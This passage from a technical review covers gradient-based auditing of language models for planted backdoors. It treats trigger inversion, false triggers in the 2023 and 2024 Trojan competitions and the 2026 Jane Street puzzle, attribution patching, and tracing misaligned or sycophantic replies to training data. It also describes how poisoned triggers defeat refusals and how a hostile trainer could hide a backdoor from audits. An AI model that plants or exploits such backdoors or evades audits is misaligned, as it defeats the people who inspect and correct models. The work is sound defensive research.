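An earlier paper from the same group, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* by Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), tried a simpler penalty, based on how similar the candidate's own activations were to those of target-class examples. It built phrases one token at a time without gradients, keeping the best 20 candidates at each length. Its measures of confidence and misclassification separated five backdoored models from five clean ones, and "seriously" was among the top five single tokens in every backdoored model. The test was small, covering one trigger phrase, one task and one kind of model.

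*CSO-LLM* uses its new objective in two kinds of search. The first adds an embedding vector to the prompt, adjusts it by gradient descent, then repeats this with more vectors, one at a time. These vectors can take any value, so gradient descent can change them in small steps, which isn't possible with tokens. But the result usually matches no real token, so this search can only show that there is a backdoor and which class it leads to. The second search builds phrases from real tokens, as in the earlier paper, so it can recover the trigger.

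To choose λ and the layer, Li and colleagues fine-tune some copies of the suspect model on clean data and others to add an extra backdoor. They pick the settings that best detect the added backdoor. The auditor therefore does not need a separate clean model for comparison, which many earlier detectors require.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a newer model with four billion parameters, trained to sort questions into seven topics. Li and colleagues planted one of two triggers in each of 40 models, either the phrase "Tell me seriously" or the rare token "mb". A detection counts only if the method also identifies the right class. The last column covers the 20 models with the three-token phrase.

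| Method | Backdoored models detected, of 40 | Clean models flagged, of 10 | Phrase tokens recovered, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CSO-LLM*, embedding search | 35 | 2 | not applicable |
| *CSO-LLM*, token search | 38 | 1 | 55 |
| Token search without the penalty | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| DBS | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| PICCOLO | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| CLIBE | 3 | 10 | not tested |
| UAT | not tested | not tested | 8 |
| GBDA | not tested | not tested | 0 |

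The embedding search is the best evidence here that gradients can detect a backdoor in a language model from clean inputs. It did almost as well as the token search in a small fraction of the time. On a smaller model, it took 20 minutes, while the token search took more than 23 hours.

Gradient-based methods did much worse at recovering the trigger. DBS, UAT and GBDA all use gradients to search for tokens, and they recovered few or none of the tokens in the phrase. But these methods also lacked the penalty, so gradients may not be why they failed. Without the penalty, even the token search that tried candidates directly recovered only 13 of the 60 tokens. The objective therefore seems to matter more than whether the search uses gradients, and a gradient-based token search with the same penalty might do better.

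The penalty also counts against real triggers whose words suggest the target class. In a test with a two-word trigger of strong praise, both versions of *CSO-LLM* missed the backdoor in all ten models. A separate filter that removes out-of-place words from inputs caught that trigger. Other words of praise also set off the backdoor fairly often, so ordinary testing would have had a better chance of exposing it.

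Both papers deal only with classifiers, whose possible answers the auditor can list in advance. Li and colleagues call free-text generation the most challenging case and leave it for future work. They expect the method to extend to answers of several tokens, as long as the list of answers is fixed. The penalty could stay the same, and the search would compute an answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

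## Is the trigger that a search returns the one that was planted?

A search such as GCG returns a string that makes the payload likely, but that doesn't show that anybody planted the string. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. If only one in 10³⁰ of them made a normal model produce a given sentence, 10¹⁷ strings would still do so, and the search needs to find only one. Some ordinary inputs also act like triggers. "Respond Spanish:", an example from *can we find whether models have been backdoored* by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, reliably changes a model's behaviour, although nobody would call it a backdoor.

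A false trigger is a string that nobody planted but that still produces the suspected payload. If an auditor wants to know whether an attacker could make a model reveal passwords, any string that does so is a weakness, planted or not. But if the auditor wants to know whether somebody tampered with the model, a false trigger leads to the wrong answer.

### Two competitions with known triggers

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge used language models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 payloads. One trigger was a sentence about investing in a company called Magic Leap, and its payload was a harmful computer command. Entrants received the original models, all the payloads, and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers.

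In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) report that their team, which won the track for the smaller model, used GCG to make the two models produce the payloads 97% and 98% of the time. The searches found hundreds of strings that worked but revealed almost nothing about the triggers the organisers had planted. The contest also scored how closely the submitted strings resembled those triggers, and no team scored above 17%. Random inputs scored about 14% to 16% because they share a few tokens with the triggers by chance.

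A more powerful search would probably not have helped. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from the planted triggers in the smaller model, it stayed at only about a third of them and moved from the rest to other strings that made the payload even more likely. In an earlier version of the model, it stayed at 5.5% of them.

The second competition, in 2024, had more varied results. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, trained five copies of the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 to refuse harmful requests unless a secret string followed them. Entrants submitted one string per model, which the organisers added to 2,300 questions the entrants had not seen. A separate network scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. Summed over the five models, the score was 12.0 with no string and −37.7 with the planted strings. The best three of the 12 valid submissions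 scored −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4.

The table shows four of the planted strings beside the winning team's. The fifth was mostly punctuation, and the team recovered the middle of it.

| Planted string | Score | Winning team's string | Score | How the team narrowed the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.0 | primitiveVigentDragakh | −7.0 | Gradients |
| SpyL4bb | −5.9 | broL4bbIll | −5.6 | Comparing models |
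| ILoveAppleJuice | −5.2 | ArmyAcubsissions… | −7.1 | Gradients |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −7.5 | GlobalactlyidesIsReal | −6.7 | Comparing models |

The team compared five models trained from the same base model, looking for tokens whose embeddings in one model differed unusually from those in the other four. This left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens for each of three models, and a random search among them returned pieces of the planted strings. For the other two models, the team used gradients to choose tokens that made the usual refusal less likely. The strings it found shared no tokens with the planted ones, yet one of them produced more harmful answers than the planted string did.

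The second-placed team also compared embeddings. It recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed only the exclamation mark in "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", helped by a hint that some of the strings were readable English. The organisers had put the planted string into a quarter of the training examples, which moves its embeddings a lot, so comparing embeddings may work less well on a real backdoor.

Rando and colleagues also tested random strings, which made the answers more harmful on average in all five models. In one model, the average score fell from 2.8 with no string to −0.5 with a random one. An auditor who finds that a string weakens a model's refusals should therefore check how much random strings weaken them.

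### False triggers created by fine-tuning

Planting a backdoor can create false triggers. Hughes and colleagues backdoored a few hundred models with between one billion and 70 billion parameters. In some, a trigger such as "pls" at the end of a prompt stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. They then tried about 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers on these models. The planted trigger usually worked well, but so did many other tokens. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only near the middle.

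Hughes and colleagues conclude that the training had made the models easier to jailbreak in general, so many inputs could get past their refusals. GCG found such inputs but never recovered the planted trigger, and neither did a version that also rewarded changes to the model's internal representation of refusal. A third method used second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes, to estimate how much each token interferes with the weights responsible for refusing. It recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, but it had an easier task because it ranked single tokens from a vocabulary, while GCG had to assemble a string.

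These results complicate the most obvious control, trying the string on the base model. If fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, a string can work on the fine-tuned model and fail on the base model without being the planted trigger.

### A puzzle in 2026

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in four language models. The warm-up model was based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had seven billion parameters. The other three were based on DeepSeek-V3 and had 671 billion each. Entrants could download the weights of all four models, and could query the three large ones and read their activations through an interface. Unlike the entrants in 2023, they did not know the payloads.

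*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how a team of two approached the puzzle. They first looked for the warm-up model's payload by exaggerating the difference between its weights and those of the base model:

W(α) = W_base + α · (W_warm-up − W_base).

Setting α to 0 gives the base model, and 1 gives the warm-up model. Values above 1 amplify whatever the fine-tuning changed. As the team raised α, the model began to spell out the golden ratio in words, starting "one point six one eight". Entrants in *Warmup task*, a forum thread started by fremko, got the same result with α between about 3 and 5.

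The team also confirmed the payload by repeatedly choosing tokens to which the warm-up model assigned a higher probability than the base model did. Several of the resulting texts also contained the golden ratio. After this check, the team used GCG with the first few digits as the target. The search returned strings such as "(pi extraordinarily", which worked on their own but were less reliable in front of a question such as "What is the capital of France?". The team therefore ran the search again with several questions and tested the results on others. Two strings still worked, one containing "Digitπ" and the other "PI scientifically".

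Those searches began with random tokens, and nothing in the golden ratio's digits would lead a search to pi unless the model connected the two, so the repeated appearance of pi was good evidence. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, gives the answers Jane Street released in May. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and about 15 of roughly 100 entrants had found it.

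The planted digits may not be an especially good trigger. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, Jane Street said the trigger was broader than intended and that general mentions of pi often set it off. In *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, a thread started by ricsonc of Jane Street, one entrant reported testing six versions of the digits, from 11 to 16 digits long. The golden ratio appeared in only 8 of about 1,200 sampled replies, while a strange prompt about filling in spaces produced it reliably. Searching for the string that works best would have led away from the digits, as it did from the planted triggers in the 2023 competition. For this model, "something about pi" is probably a better description of the trigger than any exact string.

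### Two controls that were not enough

The large models were harder. Comparing their output probabilities with the base model's led to encyclopedia-like text in Hebrew, Korean and German, and GCG often failed to converge when the team used some of this text as a target. The team then multiplied the third model's weight changes by ten in two of the three kinds of attention weights that the fine-tuning had altered. About 40% of the outputs filled up with the token "REF", so the team guessed that the payload was "REF" repeated endlessly. The same method suggested "ODE" for the first model and "Secret" for the second.

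GCG then found a string for each of these payloads, and the team ran two controls. First, they swapped the payloads, for example by searching for a string that would make the first model repeat "Secret", and these searches did not reach comparable losses. Second, they searched for the payloads in the base model, DeepSeek-V3, and found no reliable trigger. They also applied their procedure to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its base model, where it produced no coherent payload. The team still had doubts, particularly about the first two models.

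The trigger planted in the first model is a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which the number of live neighbours decides whether each cell lives or dies in the next step. When a prompt contains a board drawn with the letter O and full stops, the model counts each cell's neighbours and writes out the next board. This trigger has nothing to do with "ODE". Three entrants fully identified this backdoor. Nobody fully identified the other two backdoors, and Jane Street did not disclose their triggers, so it is unknown whether "REF" or "Secret" has any connection with them.

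The two controls could not catch this mistake because the team had chosen the payload, "ODE", by amplifying the first model's weight changes. A text chosen that way should be easier to force in that model than in the base model or the other two, whether or not it has anything to do with the backdoor. Fine-tuning changes a model in many ways, and amplification can bring out any of them. The controls were good evidence that "ODE" was connected with the first model's training, but the amplification had already suggested that.

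There were other signs that the payloads were wrong. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that the third model got stuck in loops on many short inputs, and answered "banana" by repeating "banana", so it is less surprising that it also repeated "REF". The strings GCG found for the large models also contained their own payloads, or something close: "ODE" in the first, "SecretSecret" in the second and "ref" in the third. The search may partly have found ways to make a model copy a word from its prompt. Copying can't be the whole explanation, since the first model would not repeat "Secret". An easy test for copying would have been to replace "Secret" in the second model's string with an unrelated word and see whether the model repeated that word instead.

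GCG was also badly suited to the first model's real payload, the Game of Life, because GCG needs a fixed target text and the next board depends on the board in the prompt. *Looking for backdoors* found the game by comparing the model's weights with those of the base model. Tokens containing "O" and ".O" stood out in the changes to three early layers, and Gemini, Google's language model, suggested the game when given these tokens and some of the first model's replies.

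That answer was much easier to verify than "ODE". The model gave the correct next state for both boards the entrant reports, and a random guess on a three-by-three board has a 1 in 512 chance of being right. The second model treated the same board as a drawing. The first model stopped giving the next state when the entrant replaced O with X or wrote "Solve this:" before the board. If the payload is just a fixed word, an auditor can't test it on new examples in this way.

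### What each control rules out

The table lists controls an auditor can run on a string that seems to be a trigger.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Try the string on the base model | The model already responded this way before fine-tuning |
| Try it on sibling models, fine-tuned from the same base in a similar way | Any model with this kind of training responds this way |
| Search the same model for other payloads | The search can make this model say almost anything |
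| Change the string slightly | Only part of the string matters, or many similar strings work |
| Try it on prompts the search did not use | The string only suits the prompts used to find it |
| Repeat the search from new random strings | The result depends on where the search began |

Kruger's first submission shows why the base model matters. In it, Kruger reported triggers for all three large models, based partly on their willingness to write "I hate you" 100 times, but was wrong about every model. The first model refused until its instructions included "Current date: October 2025", and it refused again with other months and years. In a retraction, Kruger attributes the compliance to the base model's tendency to play along with a role, and concludes that such tests need controls showing how often normal models do the same. Kruger had also seen the tokens "." and "O" in the first model's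 weight changes, but dismissed them as noise.

A difference from the base model still proves only that fine-tuning changed something. In fremko's thread, the warm-up model answered "Hello Claude" by saying it was Claude, while the base model said it was Qwen. Jane Street listed similar replies from the large models as false positives, even though they look like the result of a backdoor. Models with no known backdoor also misidentify themselves. *Some models don't identify with their official name* mentions that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, claims to be Claude. The best comparison would be a model with the same fine-tuning except for the backdoor. Balappanawar and colleagues gave their auditors a close approximation, but outside an experiment an auditor will rarely have one.

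Comparing sibling models can expose some side effects that a comparison with the base model misses. One entrant found a request format that made the second model reply as if it were a software tool when asked for a haiku about spring, the ocean or rain, but not about autumn or Paris. The pattern was repeatable and looked like a trigger until the entrant tried the spring request on the first model, which replied in the same style.

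Small changes to a string are harder to interpret. Before Jane Street released the answers, tushardahiya reported in *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge* that the instruction "Current year: 2025." made the model write login code that compared passwords in plain text. Without it, the model first hashed the password, which is safer. Removing the colon, changing the year to 2026 or moving the sentence into the user's message restored the hashing. These results held up in repeated tests, and the entrant was confident of having found a real family of triggers, but it was not the backdoor. "Hello." had the same effect as the instruction about the year, which suggests that the model was sensitive to small changes in its instructions.

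A narrow effect is therefore weak evidence that somebody planted it. The real warm-up trigger was broad, since many prompts about pi worked. Finding something that the working variants share and the others lack, such as the topic of pi, is more informative.

A false trigger can also work on new prompts, so testing a string on them doesn't show that it was planted. For example, the winning team's replacement for "ILoveAppleJuice" worked across 2,300 unseen questions. Repeating the search gives better evidence if independent runs return related strings, as they did for pi. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* reports only one string for each large model, so it is unclear whether other runs would have agreed. If runs return unrelated strings, an auditor should not trust any of them as the planted trigger, but a backdoor may still exist. The models in the 2023 competition had hundreds of planted triggers,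 and GCG usually moved away from them.

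## What do gradients taken inside the network add?

The searches in the last two sections all started from the input or the output. The backward pass to the input also computes the derivative of the output with respect to every activation it passes through. An auditor can use these derivatives to ask which internal features, not only which words, drove an output.

An internal derivative can be informative even where the derivative with respect to an input is zero. In the small network from the first section, s = 2a − b + 3 · ReLU(c − 5), let *h* be the output of the ReLU. At (1, 1, 0) the unit is off, so the derivative with respect to *c* is 0, but the derivative with respect to *h* is 3, as it is at every input. This tells the auditor that switching the unit on would raise the score, but not what would switch it on. *h* contributes nothing to the score at (1, 1, 0) because its value there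 is 0. As with inputs, a gradient becomes an attribution only when the auditor combines it with a change in value.

### Replacing one activation with another

Activation patching is the standard way to test whether an activation matters. It replaces the activation with its value from another prompt. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* illustrates this with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". In a second prompt Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The experimenter runs the second prompt with one activation swapped in from the first. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" moves towards "Mary", that activation carried information about who gave the bag.

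Each activation needs its own run, which soon becomes too expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching, the method that RelP modifies, estimates all the effects at once. Let M(a) be the score as a function of one activation *a*, with everything before it held fixed, and let a′ be the replacement. The straight-line approximation at *a* gives

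M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a.

This is the formula *HotFlip* uses for swapping tokens, applied inside the network. Nanda calculates that computing the estimate for every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL is about 30,000 times faster than patching.

Whether the estimate is any good depends on how much the slope changes between *a* and a′. Suppose the score depends on the activation through a sigmoid:

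M(a) = 10 / (1 + e^(−a)).

| Activation replaced | Slope at the start | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 by 0.4 | 2.5 | +1.00 | +0.99 |
| 6 by 0 | 0.025 | −0.15 | −4.98 |
| 0 by 6 | 2.5 | +15.00 | +4.98 |

The first estimate is close because the step is short. In the second row the sigmoid is saturated at 6, so the estimate misses almost the whole effect. The third row shows the same replacement in reverse, and there the estimate is three times the true effect. An auditor can therefore get very different results depending on which of the two prompts supplies the gradient.

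Underestimates do more harm than overestimates. Kramár and colleagues recommend checking the highest-ranked components by patching them, which exposes any overestimates. A component whose estimate is too low to rank among them is never checked, just as GCG never tests a token that is missing from its shortlist.

### Where the estimates go wrong

In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such misses. One was attention saturation, where a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, so the slope is close to zero. To correct for this, they recompute the softmax exactly after the replacement and use the gradient only for the rest of the network.

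The other cause was cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, with opposite signs. If the direct effect is +1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 11% makes it −0.999, so the estimated total is 0.001, a hundredth of the true value. To prevent this, the researchers repeat the backward pass, setting the gradient through a different layer to zero each time, and average the absolute values of the results.

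More recent measurements suggest that large errors are common even among the most important components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared estimates with real patching in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimate, which was 4.4 times too small.

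They correct the estimate with second derivatives. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, then

error = ½ · δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder,

provided the change is not too large. For the second row of the table, the correction only moves the estimate from −0.15 to −0.59. Splitting the replacement into five equal steps and recomputing both derivatives at each one gives −4.88, which is close to the true −4.98. In Zhang and Wang's tests, five steps cut the error from 18% to 3% for GPT-2 on the John-and-Mary task, but only from 53% to 49% for Llama-3.1-8B on recalling facts.

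Removing layer normalisation from GPT-2 Small hardly improved the estimates, even though Nanda had described it as especially troublesome. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared the ordinary model with a version fine-tuned to work without normalisation. The result fits Zhang and Wang's finding that the error comes mostly from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and is almost unrelated to the curvature at the patched neuron itself.

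The estimates are also more accurate in some models than in others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.09 between estimated and actual effects in one robot-control model. For one type of change to the input, the estimate even had the wrong sign. An auditor should therefore actually patch at least some components in the model being audited.

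Those few measurements can also improve the other estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 test, and that a component's error tended to recur across prompts. Corrections learned from a few exactly measured prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual task.

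Even if attribution patching's estimates were perfect, an auditor would still need two suitable prompts, and for a backdoor one of them must contain the trigger. With those prompts, the method can show which parts of the network carry the trigger's effect.

### Finding the features behind a bad reply

Knowing that a neuron or head mattered may not tell an auditor much, because many neurons and heads have no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder, one of the tools in Pando, rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of these directions, called latents, match a recognisable concept. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used gradients to choose among typically two million latents of OpenAI's models.

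They began with prompts that led the same model sometimes to a bad reply and sometimes to a good one, and collected pairs of replies. For a latent with direction **d**, the attribution at one token of the prompt is

−(**g** · **d**) × ((**a** − **ā**) · **d**).

Here **a** is the activation vector at that token, **ā** is its average over many prompts, and **g** is the gradient of the loss, the reply's negative log probability. This is attribution patching with the average activation as the replacement. A high score means that removing the latent's unusual activity should make the reply less likely.

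Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the scores over the prompt's tokens and subtracted the good reply's score from the bad one's. A latent that scores 1.2 for the bad reply and 1.1 for the good one has a difference of 0.1. A latent that scores 0.5 and −0.3 has a difference of 0.8 and ranks higher, although its score for the bad reply is lower. The scores of latents that support any fluent answer mostly cancel out, as shared evidence does in a logit difference. Because latents mean the same thing in every prompt, the researchers could also average over many pairs, which is harder with the pixels of a saliency map.

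To check causation, they steered the model, adding or subtracting a latent's direction in its activations while it wrote new replies. GPT-5 then graded the replies. The researchers did this for the 100 latents with the largest differences, in two case studies:

- **Broad misalignment:** a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information had also begun to behave badly on other subjects. From 35 pairs of replies, the method picked latents associated with words such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent".
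- **Undesirable validation:** a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. Here there were 148 pairs.

In both cases, subtracting many of the chosen latents made the misaligned model behave better, and adding many of them made a separate, well-behaved model behave worse. Attribution found more latents that changed the behaviour, with a larger average effect, than choosing the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the two models. Attribution also needed only the misaligned model to choose its latents.

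The same latent ranked first in both studies. It is most active on heated political writing, and the researchers call it "provocative". Adding it to the well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, the largest effects of any latent they tested. Nobody had expected the two faults to share a feature, so an auditor would want a lead like this.

Subtracting a latent from the misaligned model is the stronger of the two steering tests, because it comes closer to testing whether that model relied on the latent. A model steered by adding a direction that makes its writing violent and extreme would probably get a bad grade whatever caused the original fault. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also warn that their attribution fails on the flat part of a sigmoid, as in the table above. The method starts from bad replies, so the auditor must already have seen the behaviour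 at least once.

### Tracing a bad reply to its training examples

Once auditors have a bad reply, they may also want to know which training examples taught the model to give it. The usual gradient methods compare each example's gradient with the reply's, both taken with respect to the weights. If the two point in the same direction, a training step on the example would also have made the reply more likely. But these gradients have one number per trainable weight, and each example's effect is spread thinly over those numbers.

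Representation gradient tracing, or RepT, works with the activations of a single layer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, describe each example *z* by two vectors joined end to end:

h(z) = [activation at the prompt's last token, gradient at the response's first token].

The first part represents the prompt as the model has processed it. The second is the derivative of the loss with respect to the activations, which shows how the activations would have to change to make the response more likely. A training example's influence on a bad reply is the cosine similarity between the example's vector and the reply's.

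For the backdoor test, Li and colleagues took 5,000 ordinary instructions and poisoned 5% of them by adding the trigger "TY" to the front and changing the sentiment of the response. After fine-tuning on this data, three models produced the changed sentiment on more than 99% of triggered prompts. They then ranked the training examples by their influence on the triggered replies. The table shows the percentage of the top 100 that were poisoned, compared with 5% expected from random selection.

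| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepT | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| LESS | 8.5 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| TracIn, normalised by layer | 8.2 | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| TracIn | 6.5 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Influence functions | 5.3 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| RapidIn | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| DataInf | 5.0 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| LoGra | 4.3 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

All the methods except RepT use weight gradients, and most of them did little better than chance. RepT was also the fastest in the runtime comparison on a seven-billion-parameter model, taking 0.37 hours compared with 20 hours for influence functions.

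The test was easier than this gap suggests, though. Every poisoned prompt and every test prompt began with the trigger "TY", so the model could represent two of them similarly for that reason alone. An auditor who suspected "TY" could have searched the training data for it. Li and colleagues showed that the activation and the gradient together find harmful training examples better than either does alone, but how much the gradient adds in the backdoor test is unclear.

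RepT can also point to a phrase within a training example. For each token of a training response, it takes the dot product of that token's gradient with the summed gradients of the bad reply, after scaling each token's gradient to length 1. To test this, the researchers taught models that the symbol for silver is Na, which is actually the symbol for sodium. When a model gave "Na" as the element with atomic number 47, which is silver, the scores highlighted "Na" in training answers about Roman coins and precious metals. This is a single example, and the bad reply and the training text contain the same wrong word.

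Training examples are harder to find when they don't resemble the behaviour they cause, but weight gradients have had some success at it. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) collected such answers from two misaligned models and compared their gradients with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. When one insecure and one secure example were paired at random, the insecure one scored higher 60% of the time for a Qwen model and 87% of the time for a Mistral model. Using only the last four blocks of the network and compressing the gradients made it possible to process all 939,343 examples of a training set in about an hour on eight processors.

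Like attributions to the input, these rankings depend on which number is used to represent the behaviour. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), from the same group as RepT, computed influences exactly in a small model. Ranking training examples by their effect on a logit gave a markedly different order from ranking them by their effect on the loss. They also found that similarity-based scores can hide the examples responsible for a specific behaviour, which is a reason for caution about RepT.

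For models trained by reinforcement learning, *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) found that gradient size and text fluency often dominate the rankings, and that the rankings change between training runs. It recommends checking that a method beats ranking by gradient size alone.

### Searching for behaviour without a payload

The methods so far all need a bad reply to explain. Unsupervised steering search, introduced in 2024, needs neither a trigger nor a payload. It looks for a vector **θ** that, when added to the activations of an early layer, changes the activations of a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, it maximises

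Σ ‖Z(**θ**) − Z(0)‖², with the length of **θ** fixed at *R*,

where Z(**θ**) is the later layer's activation vector at a token with **θ** added, Z(0) is the vector without it, and the sum runs over the prompt's tokens. The search starts from a random **θ** and follows the gradient of this sum. It then repeats the process, keeping each new vector at right angles to the earlier ones so that they do not all produce the same change. Finally, a person reads what the model writes with each vector added.

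This could reveal a backdoor for the same reason that the derivative with respect to *h* was 3 while the unit was off. On a clean prompt, the part of the network that produces the payload is inactive but still there, and adding a vector inside the network may activate it. If the vector's length *R* is too small, the replies hardly change, and if it is too large, they turn to gibberish. Random vectors of the same length as the useful ones mostly made the model rephrase its reply.

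The method's developer tested it on two small Qwen models fine-tuned to add numbers step by step, with two backdoors. When certain numbers in the problem were both 0, the model wrote that it loved cheese, and when they were 0 and 1, it repeated "I HATE YOU". The search produced 100 vectors for each model from one clean prompt, and some of them brought out planted behaviour in both models. However, the developer had tuned the settings by hand, which is easier when the planted behaviours are already known.

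A third, subtler backdoor made the model multiply one particular pair of numbers when it should have added them. The search never found it, despite many attempts with different settings. Sudden shouting is easy to notice and probably takes the model far from its usual activations, while a wrong sum looks much like a right one. Sabotaged code would resemble the wrong sum more than the shouting.

A more basic objection is that a strong enough optimiser can force a model to do things it would never otherwise do. Researchers can make even an untrained network produce a chosen fact by adjusting its input vectors, so producing a fact this way does not prove that the network had learned it. The developers reply that their search only maximises the distance between activations and does not aim at any particular text, so whatever behaviour appears is a side effect. They also point out that the search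 brought out the planted backdoors, which the models had learned in training.

The reply is convincing as far as the content goes. Nothing in the objective mentions cheese, so the model must have supplied it. An arithmetic experiment supports this. An unmodified model answered directly and got 11% right, while one vector made it reason step by step and get 63% right on new problems. A single fixed vector could hardly contain the answers, so the ability was probably already in the model.

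But the model might never behave this way without the vector. One vector made a larger Qwen model answer ambiguous questions, such as how to tame a cat, as if they were about *Minecraft*, which is not a backdoor. Adding a vector can also put a network into a state that no prompt produces. Similarly, entrants in the Jane Street puzzle obtained the "ODE" by exaggerating a model's weight changes, and although it came from the model, it was not the payload.

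An auditor can run the same search on the base model and set aside whatever appears in both. The auditor can then use GCG to look for a prompt that produces any remaining suspicious text without the vector. If GCG finds one, the model can behave this way on a real input, although the prompt may still be a false trigger. If it finds none, the behaviour may exist only under steering, or GCG may be unable to find the trigger.

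## Can gradients be trusted if whoever trained the model is hiding something?

Some hidden behaviours arise by accident. The pneumonia classifier learned to rely on a metal token without anyone intending it, and nobody had altered its gradients to mislead an audit. Other behaviours come from a trainer who expects an audit and can choose the data, the weights and the training procedure to get past it. Such a trainer can also make the model's attributions highlight inputs other than the ones it relies on.

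Most experiments with planted behaviours fall between these two situations, but for gradient methods they are closer to the accident. The experimenters chose the behaviour deliberately, then trained it into the model by ordinary means without trying to disguise it from gradient methods. Where they did add concealment, it was mostly against questioning. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, trained against confession, which targets what a model writes about itself rather than its gradients. The detection rates in earlier sections therefore show how well gradient methods work when the trainer isn't trying to defeat them. The best evidence on how well they work when the trainer is trying comes from theory.

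### Backdoors planted through training data

How much a hostile trainer can hide depends partly on how they insert the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies a trainer who can act only through the labels of poisoned examples. The trainer uses a secret rule to choose which inputs are triggers, pairs them with the payload, and trains the model as usual.

Suppose a trainer plants a secret rule by training the model on 10,000 labelled examples, and the finished model also responds correctly to triggers it has never seen. The training procedure has then learned the rule from those examples. An auditor with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. The trainer therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the auditor to learn the same way.

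Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using rules that determined which sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 were triggers. Under the simple rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the auditor's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under the hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sets of models stayed at about 50%, which is chance, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

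In the argument, the auditor has labelled examples of the trigger, which auditors usually lack. Kaneko therefore also tried collecting them with PICCOLO, one of the trigger inversion methods that *CSO-LLM* was compared with. In this test, an input was a trigger only if it contained all of *k* secret strings. PICCOLO proposed inputs, and the backdoored model's responses supplied the labels. The auditor needed no more examples than with perfect labels for one or two strings, and roughly three times as many for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

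This fits the earlier example of a three-token trigger, where the slope was tiny until most of the trigger was in place. The search also started with the payload, "I HATE YOU", an advantage few auditors have.

### A limit on what any gradient can reveal

A trainer who controls more than the labels can hide a backdoor more effectively. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable even to an auditor who has all the weights, and therefore all the gradients.

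Their white-box proofs cover two simple kinds of model, one that learns from random Fourier features and one with a single hidden layer of random ReLUs. The first proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, and the second assumes the same of certain problems about finding a hidden clique in a random graph. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the limit to some deep feedforward networks with a fixed random first layer, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and whole-number inputs. None of these proofs covers the standard transformers behind today's language models. Bogdanov and colleagues mention another result that covers some language models, but describe it as far from practical.

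These results concern an auditor who has only the model and must decide whether it contains a backdoor. Deciding whether one particular input is a trigger is easier.

### The detection game

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this easier task as a game between an attacker and a defender. The functions in the game output 0 or 1 and all come from some class F, such as decision trees of a certain size.

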